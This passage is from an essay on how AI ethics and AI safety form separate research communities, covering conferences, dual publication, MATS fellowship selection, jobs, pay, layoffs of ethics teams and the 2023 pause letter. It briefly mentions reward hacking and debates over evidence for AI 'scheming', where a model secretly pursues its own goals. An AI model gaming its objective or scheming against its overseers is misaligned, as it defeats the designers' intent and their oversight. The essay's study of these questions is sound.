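General AI conferences are a third option for researchers who work between AI ethics and AI safety. AAAI's January 2026 conference had an alignment track with its own review criteria, meant to put alignment questions on the same level as research on AI capabilities. The organisers asked how to evaluate model safety and the effectiveness of alignment techniques, with "human-centered approaches" as well as technical ones. They also asked how the people whom AI affects could help choose the values that systems follow.

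The student could address both questions by using her data to test whether caseworkers' judgements of need would be a better target than past spending, and by asking claimants which kinds of need the system should count. In principle, she would not have to call the paper ethics or safety. But a track that invites both kinds of work can still get two separate sets of papers, one from technical researchers on evaluation and one from social scientists on participation.

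Prizes can also attract work on a subject. A grant pays a few chosen people, but a prize can lead many people to work on a question and pay only the winners. If a $20,000 prize for the best demonstration of a misspecified objective drew 40 entries that each took two weeks, the sponsor would get 80 weeks of work at $250 a week. Many of the entrants would also have learned the vocabulary and read the papers that the judges recommended. The student could enter the analysis she already has with a new introduction, which would take her little work but would be weak evidence that the prize had changed her research.

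To find out whether a prize draws people into a field, one would need to know what the entrants, including those who lost, worked on before and after entering. The losers matter most because winners also get money and publicity that could keep them in the field.

### Writing the result twice

The student might try to publish in both communities. FAccT's guide for 2027 submissions rules out papers that are "substantially similar" to work already published or under review elsewhere (FAccT, 2026). Preprints are allowed, so she could probably post her result on a forum first, but she could not send nearly the same paper to FAccT and another peer-reviewed conference. FAccT also has a non-archival option, which publishes only the abstract and leaves the author free to send the full paper to a journal. It is mainly for lawyers and other scholars who normally publish in journals, and only 11 of the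 218 papers accepted in 2025 used it.

The two versions would need different vocabularies and citations. In the fairness version, she would write about claimants, entitlement and the right to contest a decision, and cite research on welfare administration and discrimination law. In the safety version, she would write about proxies, objectives and oversight, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. A reader from either field might conclude from a missing reference that she did not know the subject.

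Changing the evidence would take her longer than changing the wording. Ethics reviewers might ask for interviews, which could require approval from a university ethics committee. In 2025 FAccT's reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers for possible ethical problems, most often because a study of people did not mention such approval. For safety readers she would instead have to train several models of increasing ability, and neither kind of evidence could replace the other.

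The cost of the second version can be estimated with invented but plausible figures.

| Work | Fairness version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Data and analysis that both versions use | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Additional evidence | 8 weeks of interviews | 6 weeks of tests on more capable models |
| Reading, writing and revising | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total for one version alone | 32 weeks | 28 weeks |

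Both versions together would take 40 weeks, because she does the shared work only once. The second paper therefore adds 8 or 12 weeks, depending on which she writes first. That seems a good use of her time, since a new project would take 28 or 32.

Over several projects, however, the student's disadvantage comes mainly from readers who disregard half her work. In 160 weeks, a fairness specialist could write five papers and a safety specialist between five and six. The student, writing two versions each time, would have four of each. Someone who valued both kinds would count eight papers, more than either specialist has. An ethics department that ignored her safety papers would count 20% fewer papers for her than for the fairness specialist, and a safety group that ignored her fairness papers would count 30% fewer for her than for the safety specialist.

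She would fall further behind the specialists if the two versions had less in common. If the shared work took only five weeks, she would have 32% fewer fairness papers than the fairness specialist and 48% fewer safety papers than the safety specialist. Boundary researchers who can reuse a large dataset or the same experiments can write for two audiences more easily than those who start almost from scratch for each.

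### The four sites that Ahmed and colleagues studied

The most detailed account of how the safety community forms is a 2024 article in the journal First Monday by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and asked what social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain it.

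Their study describes four sites: online community-building, which includes web forums and career advice; forecasting when AI will reach certain abilities; safety research itself; and prize competitions. The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another and have merged overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety into one community. For instance, a student might join a university group, start reading the forums, take a job at an AI company and read safety papers on the forums in her spare time. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community's ideas spread to people who have never used its forums.

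Selection, inducement and labelling could work together in this way. Forum posts introduce a newcomer to problems the community considers important, a competition gives her a reason to work on one, and other members can recognise her as one of their own. No single organisation has to plan the sequence. Ahmed and colleagues also think that evaluating the community's claims requires understanding this culture, because they think it joins moral convictions to claims about what is true.

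The Princeton group's account is better evidence of how the AI safety community holds together than of what separates it from AI ethics. The group chose not to study other communities in depth, so it could not say whether ethics researchers' conferences, reading lists and fellowships work in much the same way. It also studied the places where members are most committed. Someone who works on robustness in a computer science department and has never visited LessWrong may be a safety researcher by topic but hardly part of the community the group describes. The group had a second project on the everyday work of alignment researchers, which could show how much of that work depends on the four sites.

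### Whether safety's own venues made it insular

Critics say the safety community has become insular by publishing for itself. Transformer, which reports on AI and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, argues that safety researchers avoided academia's slow pace but lost outside scrutiny and some public trust. Krueger has asked safety researchers outside academia why they do not publish in machine-learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

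Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, do not engage with academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. A reviewer who knew the older work could prevent this, but a forum may have no such reader.

Some researchers have also criticized the evidence for AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They compared studies of scheming with experiments from about 50 years ago that tried to teach language to apes, and worried that safety researchers, like the earlier scientists, would see what they expected to see. Most papers on scheming, they wrote, came from a small, overlapping set of authors in one close-knit community. They argued that scientists who take scheming seriously should study it more carefully. That is a reason to include reviewers who doubt the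 hypothesis, but a forum does not guarantee such reviewers, and a conference of like-minded people might not have them either.

Defenders of the forums argue first that they are faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years could reasonably think a paper delayed that long would come out too late to help.

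Speed is a good reason to post a paper early but a weaker reason never to submit it to a conference, since machine-learning researchers of all kinds already publish preprints and send the same work for review later. AIES decides in eight weeks, and authors can use the preprint in the meantime. The answers Krueger got suggest that habit, unfamiliarity and satisfaction with existing colleagues are reasons too. Submitting and attending can still take weeks of revision and travel, which a small organisation may be unable to spare.

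The other defence is that academic venues would not have been open to this work. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment and existential risk "very fringe". Researchers with proposals for controlling machines that did not exist could find readers on a forum when no conference had suitable reviewers. LessWrong still allows longer and more detailed discussions than academic venues usually host, and people without a university position can take part.

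This defence is stronger for the early years than for today. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a very popular topic in academic computer science. Roytburg and Miller's collection of conference papers includes thousands on safety, so by the early 2020s the topic alone was not keeping work out. Authors no longer have to build their own venues, although those with an unusual method or a speculative argument may still find a forum more welcoming.

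The history also makes it difficult to say whether the divide or the separate venues came first. If supporters of alignment built forums because academics dismissed it, the venues were partly a result of the divide. They could then have widened it, as younger researchers learned to write for readers who already agreed about the risks. A study could test this by comparing how often people who began on the forums and people who began on similar topics at universities later worked with someone from AI ethics. The two groups would need to have started with similar views about AI risk, since people who already worried most about extinction were probably more likely to choose the forums.

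Ethics venues have a similar problem. *Four Years of FAccT* includes complaints of insularity from people inside the conference. In 2025, FAccT's chairs wrote that the conference's "big tent" had room for improvement, and they hoped later organisers would attract more researchers from the areas of responsible and safe computing that it represents less well.

### Venues meant for both communities

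The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both communities in its name. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper its conference published, describe its community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment". There is enough work to fill such a conference. Its proceedings had reached a second volume by July 2026, and that volume's first issue ran to more than 660 pages, judging by the page numbers of Roytburg and Miller's paper.

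It is harder to tell whether a joint conference mixes the communities. Two conferences could each have 50 safety papers and 50 ethics papers, with the same session titles, speakers and numbers of papers on each subject. At one, every paper might come from a team within a single field, while at the other, 40 papers might have authors from both. Only the authors' earlier work would show this difference.

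A keyword count like Roytburg and Miller's would probably overstate the mixing at IASEAI, because an author writing for a conference on safe and ethical AI has good reason to use terms from both fields, even if her experiments belong entirely to one. Their own paper uses both vocabularies throughout, but one of them was in a machine-learning department and the other in a computer science department. A better test would classify authors by what they had published before the conference existed, then count the papers co-authored by people from both groups.

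Even that would not show that the conference caused the collaboration, because people who already worked together would be especially likely to submit. It would be more informative to follow people who first attended without a co-author from the other field and see how many later wrote with someone they met there. A conference with only two volumes of proceedings is too young for this, since new collaborators may need a year or more to meet, do the research and publish it.

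A joint conference's choice of reviewers would also affect which papers it accepts. Suppose a safety reviewer accepts half of all specialist safety papers but only a fifth of specialist ethics papers, an ethics reviewer does the reverse, and each accepts 35% of boundary papers. If the organisers send every paper to a reviewer from its own field, specialists have a 50% chance of acceptance and boundary researchers 35%. If each paper has to satisfy one reviewer from each field, and they decide independently, a specialist's chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, while a boundary researcher's falls to 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%. This rule gives boundary work a small advantage, but it would reject about 90% of papers, so few specialists would bother to submit.

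FAccT's matching by focus area is closer to the first arrangement, since a legal scholar's paper gets legal reviewers and a system builder's gets technical ones. This is fairer to both, and it lets a conference cover many disciplines without requiring everybody to agree on standards. It also lets researchers from different disciplines publish at the same conference without reading each other's work. The student's paper would need reviewers who understand both model training and welfare offices, and the organisers would have to find them individually for each such paper.

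Listing topics from both fields in a call for papers is a smaller step than having reviewers from both fields assess papers together. FAccT listed sociotechnical work on safety in its 2026 and 2027 calls, and AAAI has an alignment track. These give the student two respectable places to submit, and she might not have to choose a label in either. But she would still have to persuade whichever reviewers she got, and the calls do not show how many such papers reviewers accept. The organisers of both conferences could publish that number, with the authors' earlier fields, from records they already keep.

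## Training programmes, jobs and pay

A researcher can publish in both communities but usually has one employer. AI safety has built its own route into paid work, from student groups and career advice to short fellowships that lead to jobs at companies and non-profits. AI ethics depends more on the usual academic route of a doctorate followed by a university post, with research non-profits and company teams as alternatives.

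### Student groups and career advice

Many people in AI safety met the subject as students. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked which four things had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group. A fifth named 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with roots in effective altruism that advises people how to do the most good with their careers. Open Philanthropy was partly evaluating its own grants, since it paid for many of these programmes. It also questioned only people who had entered the field or come close, so the survey doesn't measure how many students joined a group and lost interest.

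Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research took this route. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant. He then paused his doctorate, joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and founded Apollo afterwards. The grant helped him work on a subject he had already chosen.

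Besides giving free advice, 80,000 Hours runs a job board and looks for candidates on employers' behalf. Employers fill roughly half the jobs it searches for with people who were never in its database. The board lists only jobs that its staff think could do a lot of good. A student who relies on it will see openings that fit the organisation's view of which problems matter most, and may never hear of a post at an ethics non-profit.

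### MATS and other fellowships

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. The mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at non-profits and in government. MATS counted 446 fellows in its first four years. In summer 2026 it paid each fellow $15,000 for 12 weeks and covered housing, meals and travel. That autumn it began running three cohorts a year.

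Applications to the MATS fellowship rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. This is one of a set of unsigned analyses of the fellowship's admissions hosted outside the MATS website, so they deserve less trust than MATS's official figures. The analyses report about 120 offers for summer 2026, or 5.5% of applicants, in line with the 4–7% that MATS gives publicly.

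Other programmes vary widely in size and selectivity. A fellowship in Cape Town on cooperation between AI systems had 10 places and accepted about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. SPAR, an unpaid remote programme that can be done part-time, took about 300 people in one round. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish one in 2026.

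MATS said that applying to its autumn 2026 round takes one or two hours, but that covers only the start of the process. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an earlier round without getting an offer: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. yeedrag recommends putting effort into the general application because most safety fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers. A second safety application therefore takes little extra time. An application to an ethics employer would probably need new answers, which gives someone with little time a reason to keep applying to safety programmes.

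### How MATS chooses people

MATS says its only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks, and it wants applicants who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance". For summer 2026 it asked them to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth on their lists of preferred candidates, but only 3.8% of the bottom fifth. Given the number of applicants in each fifth, about 59% of the listed candidates came from the top two fifths and about 21% from the bottom two.

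If the reference order ranks catastrophic risks first, as the programme's goal suggests, an applicant who worried most about discrimination would have scored low. But the figures do not show that mentors chose people for their opinions, because applicants who knew the field could probably guess the preferred order and may have had better research records.

But familiarity alone seems a poor explanation. A successful applicant had about a 65% chance of having a higher risk-ranking score than an unsuccessful one, where 50% would mean the score was uninformative. The same comparison gave only about 53% for the number of kinds of safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes. The analysts attribute most of the risk ranking's effect to early screening, but its figure was still 61% among applicants for empirical research who had reached the last stage.

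The scoring formula for empirical research matters more directly to boundary researchers. A language model graded applicants' materials, and MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. MATS first multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen mentors, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

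Suppose the doctoral student who studies the welfare-ranking system scores 80 out of 100 for research, 70 for technical skills and 80 for soft skills.

| Relevance of her experience | Adjusted research score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 76.5 |
| Adjacent | 68 | 70.5 |
| Distant | 48 | 60.5 |

She loses 16 points if the model classes her experience as distant. To make them up, she would have to raise her technical score by almost 46 points, to more than 100. Her experiments are the same in every row. The model might well class them as direct if she describes them as tests of a misspecified objective, but as distant if she focuses on unfair treatment of claimants. Mentors have good reason to want relevant experience, because 12 weeks is a short time to learn a new subject. But the formula also rewards anyone who can describe old work in the mentors' vocabulary.

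According to MATS (2026), a reference from a safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines mentors' ratings of 86 fellows admitted in the preceding cohort. Of these, 32 had a referee at a safety organisation and 10 had one from social science, the humanities or policy. Mentors rated those 10 fellows at 7.44 out of 10 on average, the same as the other 76.

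Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. They had also won their places in a competition where applicants with unusual backgrounds may have needed to be stronger in other ways. Because the ratings cover only accepted applicants, they can't show whether mentors would have been equally happy with the applicants they rejected.

People connected with MATS disagree about how much commitment to safety should count. Chris Ackerman argued in a memo that the programme should filter for it more strictly. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter said that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, usually in machine learning, and welcomed the change. The commenter's approach would help a fairness researcher who is good at machine learning much more than a sociologist.

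### First permanent posts in AI safety

Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They considered their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a trusted colleague who had, better evidence than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers also had few senior people to supervise beginners, so they looked for recruits who needed little help. A fellowship gives employers three months to watch someone work.

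These employers would therefore read the student's CV differently from how a university department would. Her FAccT paper would show that reviewers had accepted one piece of her work, but a MATS mentor could tell a hiring manager how she handles a failed experiment. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 people credited the fellowship with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to reply, and those who did were probably more successful than average.

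AI safety has few jobs for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count covers only organisations whose listings a computer could read and leaves out the largest AI companies.

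*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed the safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised from March 2023 to March 2026. Among the employers Zurek classified by type, AI companies posted 645 jobs, non-profits 440, public institutions 386 and universities 229. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, posted 215 of the public institutions' jobs.

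Nearly half of the AI companies' jobs called for information security skills and 37% for research skills, but only 14% called for policy skills, compared with 55% of jobs in public institutions. A boundary researcher who studies how governments buy or regulate AI would therefore find more suitable openings in government and non-profits than at AI companies. The board misses jobs that employers fill privately and may list some jobs more than once.

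MATS says that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 alumni work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and the policy research organisation RAND. These people had already told MATS they cared about catastrophic risk, so many would presumably have looked for such work without the fellowship.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a new model. A fourth had become a postdoctoral researcher working on topics other than alignment.

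People who stay in safety often move between kinds of employer. The social science students who mapped 200 safety papers found 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, but this group made up over 60% of the people who most often linked others in the network. Most of them had changed employer in mid-career rather than gone from study to a first job. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote many papers but worked less with outsiders.

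A commenter doubted that 200 papers were enough, since MATS fellows alone had contributed to about 185. The students also noted that fellows often give their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The map covers only safety papers, so it can show movement between sectors within safety but not whether anyone came from ethics.

### How many people work in AI safety

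In a September 2025 count, the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same compiler had estimated 400 for 2022. The 2025 count lists 115 organisations and research groups, whose staff numbers the compiler estimated mainly from their websites.

The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. Apart Research appears twice among the technical groups, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley reported 18 technical staff, but the list had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where researchers also study the ethics and history of AI, guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff were relevant. The total also counts 15 people at AI Now as safety staff, though most people in either field would place them in AI ethics.

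Other figures suggest that the total is too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. If about 80% of MATS's 446 fellows work in safety, they alone would fill nearly a third of the 1,100 posts. The count includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, but Zurek found 253 safety and security postings from the company in three years. Many of those were security jobs that the compiler may not have meant to include, but the gap is large. As one commenter pointed out, the count also misses people who work on safety at organisations with a different main purpose.

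Even so, the fellowships seem to train far more people than the field can employ. The field grew from 400 to 1,100 staff in three years, or about 40% a year. At that rate, it would add about 440 posts in 2026, or one for every five people who finish a fellowship. Even if the field were really twice as large, more than two people would finish a fellowship for each new post. Some people complete several fellowships and others return to a degree, so the competition is probably less severe than that. But MATS's figure of 80% is unlikely to hold for fellowships in general.

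### Careers in AI ethics

The student could instead specialise in algorithmic fairness, finish her doctorate and apply for a postdoctoral post. A selection committee would look at her publications, her teaching and letters from her supervisors, a kind of reference that safety employers discount. A computer science department would recognise a FAccT paper, while a law or sociology department might prefer a journal article.

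Research non-profits such as AI Now and DAIR are small, and their jobs depend on grants that last a few years. Given what their funders look for, experience with a claimants' organisation would probably help the student more there than a coding test.

Technology companies offer a third kind of job. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees had ordinary job titles such as researcher, engineer and programme manager. Some companies had a dedicated responsible-AI team, while others gave the work to teams handling user safety or elections and civic life. Someone with such a title can move to another part of the company fairly easily, but an outside employer may not realise from her CV that she worked on ethics.

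*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports interviews with staff who worked on product ethics at eight technology companies. Their teams were new and small, and relied heavily on contractors and volunteers. An engineer who volunteers to review products for bias gains experience but may have no job title or manager's reference to prove it. AI safety fellowships give newcomers a recognised name for their CV and a mentor who can vouch for them.

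Early choices can close off one field without anyone intending it. Suppose employers in both fields want two referees who have worked closely with a candidate, and a student has two free summers. If she spends both on safety fellowships, or both at ethics organisations, she will have two suitable referees for jobs in that field. If she spends one summer in each field, she will be one referee short in both. Her supervisor could be the second referee for a university job, but a safety employer who does not know the supervisor might give the letter little weight.

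### Pay

MATS's summer stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, over 60% more than the $40,000 that FLI pays its doctoral fellows in AI existential safety. MATS also covers housing and meals. A student who can't afford an unpaid summer may choose MATS for the financial support alone.

Permanent posts in safety can pay very well. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised a technical job in London on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Its three pay bands ranged from £100,000 to £290,000. 80,000 Hours offered £112,000 to £130,000 for a non-research post in London, finding candidates for its searches. Two advertisements can't show what the field pays on average, especially as employers who pay well are probably more willing to publish salaries.

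Grants give a rough idea of what ethics non-profits can afford. One of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants would pay one person at the top of the London scale for less than two years, so an ethics non-profit could hardly compete for a machine-learning engineer who had such an offer. But the difference in pay may depend more on the type of employer than on the field. An engineer on a company's responsible-AI team is presumably on the same pay scale as its other engineers, and a university lecturer who works on alignment earns a lecturer's salary.

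### Dismissals and layoffs

Google lost both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within about three months in the winter of 2020–21. After Gebru's departure, a Google executive posted a memo online claiming that she had broken the company's rules for publishing research. Other employees said that Google did not generally enforce those rules for others, according to an account carried by Prasashan. Google's stated reasons in both cases concerned conduct rather than cost. A researcher deciding whether to join a company could reasonably conclude from these cases that critical work might put her job at risk.

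In the layoffs that followed, companies cutting costs mainly gave up ethics teams. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he laid off Rumman Chowdhury and the team she led, which worked on machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Early in 2023 Microsoft laid off the whole ethics and society team in its AI organisation as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team made sure that product designers followed Microsoft's principles for AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules.

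The Microsoft team had already shrunk before the layoffs. It had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Mackie's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023), but Microsoft later moved most of them to other parts of the company. Microsoft said the team had fewer than 10 members by the time of the layoffs, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. Mackie, drawing on Platformer's reporting, attributes the team's end largely to pressure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's models to customers faster.

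Information Age also reports the Financial Times's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter together laid off dozens of people who worked on responsible AI. Technology companies had cut more than 300,000 jobs since the previous year, according to Fortune (2023), so ethics staff were a tiny share of the total. Because there were already so few of them, that doesn't show that they were safer than other employees. Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team but kept the great majority of its staff. The interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* confirm that layoffs in ethics teams kept recurring in the years up to 2024.

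Safety researchers also lost employers. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and according to the 2025 count of the field, MIRI's technical research and an alignment group at New York University ended the same year. But the count also lists 15 technical safety groups that started in 2024, so researchers who lost their posts had new employers to approach, although most of the new groups had only a handful of staff.

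Companies still do ethics work. For example, Google researchers are among FAccT's programme chairs. In 2026, AI safety has too few jobs for beginners and too few senior people to train them.

### Whether jobs drew people into safety

If jobs and pay had moved many people from ethics to safety, safety fellowships should include many former ethics researchers. The referees of the 86 MATS fellows offer a weak test of this. Forty fellows had a referee from academic AI or machine learning, and only 10 had one from social science, the humanities or policy. Ethics researchers who interview claimants or write about discrimination law are therefore unlikely to make up much of the intake. Those who build fairness metrics might be among the 40, since their referees would also be machine-learning academics.

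MATS could better test its own influence by comparing the later careers of the 120 people who got offers for summer 2026 with those of the roughly 63 on its waiting list, who came close to getting one. If many people on the list ended up in AI ethics while similar fellows stayed in safety, the fellowship would have influenced which field people entered. If both groups went into safety at the same rate, MATS would mostly have chosen people already headed there. The comparison would need to leave out anyone who later got a place from the list.

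The clearest movement so far is out of both fields. Many people who finish safety fellowships will not find a safety job, and the two MATS alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team now build models. Microsoft moved engineers, designers and philosophers from its ethics team to other parts of the company before closing the team. MATS reports that AI companies largely use their own engineering staff to fill posts for building safety measures into products, so engineers from such teams may later return through safety jobs, a route that would not be open to the philosophers.

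## Political affiliation and public labels

Other people can assign a researcher to AI ethics or AI safety because of a single signature, donor or word. This became easier in 2023, when open letters about AI put thousands of names on public lists.

### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had funded safety research since 2015, released its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, on 28 March. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI development could continue.

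FLI raised concerns from both communities, asking whether humanity should let machines flood the media with propaganda and take over all jobs, and whether it should risk losing control of its civilisation. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, FLI cited 12 works. Most came from safety researchers and writers, including Bostrom, but the first was a FAccT paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", over which Timnit Gebru had left Google. The title compares language models to parrots that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them.

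Gebru and her co-authors, including Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, objected three days after the release. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and noted that they had proposed some of them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations and distracted from harms companies were already causing.

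| | FLI's letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A race to build systems that nobody can understand or control | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and power in a few hands |
| Most urgent step | A six-month pause in training the largest models | Laws that make companies disclose training data and model designs |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability and independent audits | Companies answer for what their products do |
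| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money; the people most affected need a say |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |

The two sides were closer on regulation than their language suggests. Gebru and her co-authors exaggerated in writing that FLI addressed none of the ongoing harms, since FLI had asked about propaganda and proposed watermarks. They were right that it had not mentioned exploited workers or the use of people's data without consent. A pause on larger models would also not have helped people whom existing models were harming.

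Gebru and her co-authors had a deeper objection to how FLI described the problem. FLI described laboratories as "locked in" a race to build powerful minds and said society would have to cope with the results. Gebru and her co-authors replied that companies choose to race for profit, and that calling software a mind shifts responsibility from its builders to the machine. A safety researcher could accept this and still want a pause, because a company may be unable to control a system even if it is fully responsible for it.

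The reply also called FLI, the letter's source, a "longtermist organization" and longtermism a dangerous ideology. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to the reply, FLI generally favoured a future of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people, none of which the letter mentions. The reply's writers were not surprised that such an organisation had produced the letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

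FLI's donors also affected how people read the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 gift at about $4.2 million, the largest that FLI listed. It added that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company with most to lose from a pause, and had left on poor terms. These facts give a reason to question Musk's motives, but they don't show that he influenced the text, and they are even weaker evidence about the thousands of other people who signed it.

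### What a signature showed

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the letter's early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

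They signed mainly because they thought companies were moving too fast and wanted to say so in public. Some hoped the letter would give developers an excuse to be cautious when their competitors were not. Others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, environmental damage, concentrated power and "AI colonialism", most of which would fit easily into a FAccT programme.

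The study is a course paper without peer review, and three-quarters of the people contacted for it did not contribute. Signatories who felt misunderstood had the most reason to reply, so the share who feared extinction was probably higher among all signatories than among those who replied. Still, the replies show that people signed for very different reasons.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers think loss of control is the most serious risk from AI. If 40% of them sign a letter, along with 10% of the other 800, there will be 80 signatories from each group. A signature then raises the chance that someone holds this view from 20% to 50%. That is useful information, but a colleague who assumes every signatory holds this view will be wrong half the time.

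The doctoral student who studies the welfare-ranking system might sign because she wants independent audits, and her city's system has never had one. But fairness researchers who see her name alongside Musk's might treat her signature like a safety fellowship on her CV, and most of her co-authors could soon be safety researchers.

PC Gamer cites a report that some signatures on the list were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute then began to verify new names. This may explain why Struckman and Kupiec counted over 50,000 signatures in the first two months, while the institute now shows 31,810.

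That May, more than 350 people signed a second public statement, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not also call for watermarks or audits, so signing it was clearer evidence of a person's beliefs.

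But it also listed independent researchers alongside the heads of the companies that ethics researchers most often criticise. Bristow and colleagues explain that this can look suspicious because talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful, which helps it attract investors and staff, and can draw regulators' attention away from copyright or surveillance. Academics who sign in good faith may therefore help the companies. The argument is weaker for the March letter, because FLI was asking the same companies to stop their most valuable work.

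### Words that assign people to a side

Ordinary terms can also label researchers. Bristow and colleagues object to the custom of calling ethics concerns "near-term" and safety concerns "long-term". Discrimination will not end soon, and loss of control could cause serious harm within ten years. The terms can also suggest that one group is short-sighted and the other far-sighted. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety problem for the people it affects. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism when a system wrongly denies someone a job or a loan.

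Researchers in one community may therefore take a standard phrase from the other as an insult. Some readers would think the student had taken a side by writing "misspecified objective" where they expected "discrimination". Bristow and colleagues also collected deliberate insults. People on the ethics side called safety concerns pseudo-religious and language models "spicy autocorrect", while people on the safety side called ethics concerns politically one-sided "pet issues".

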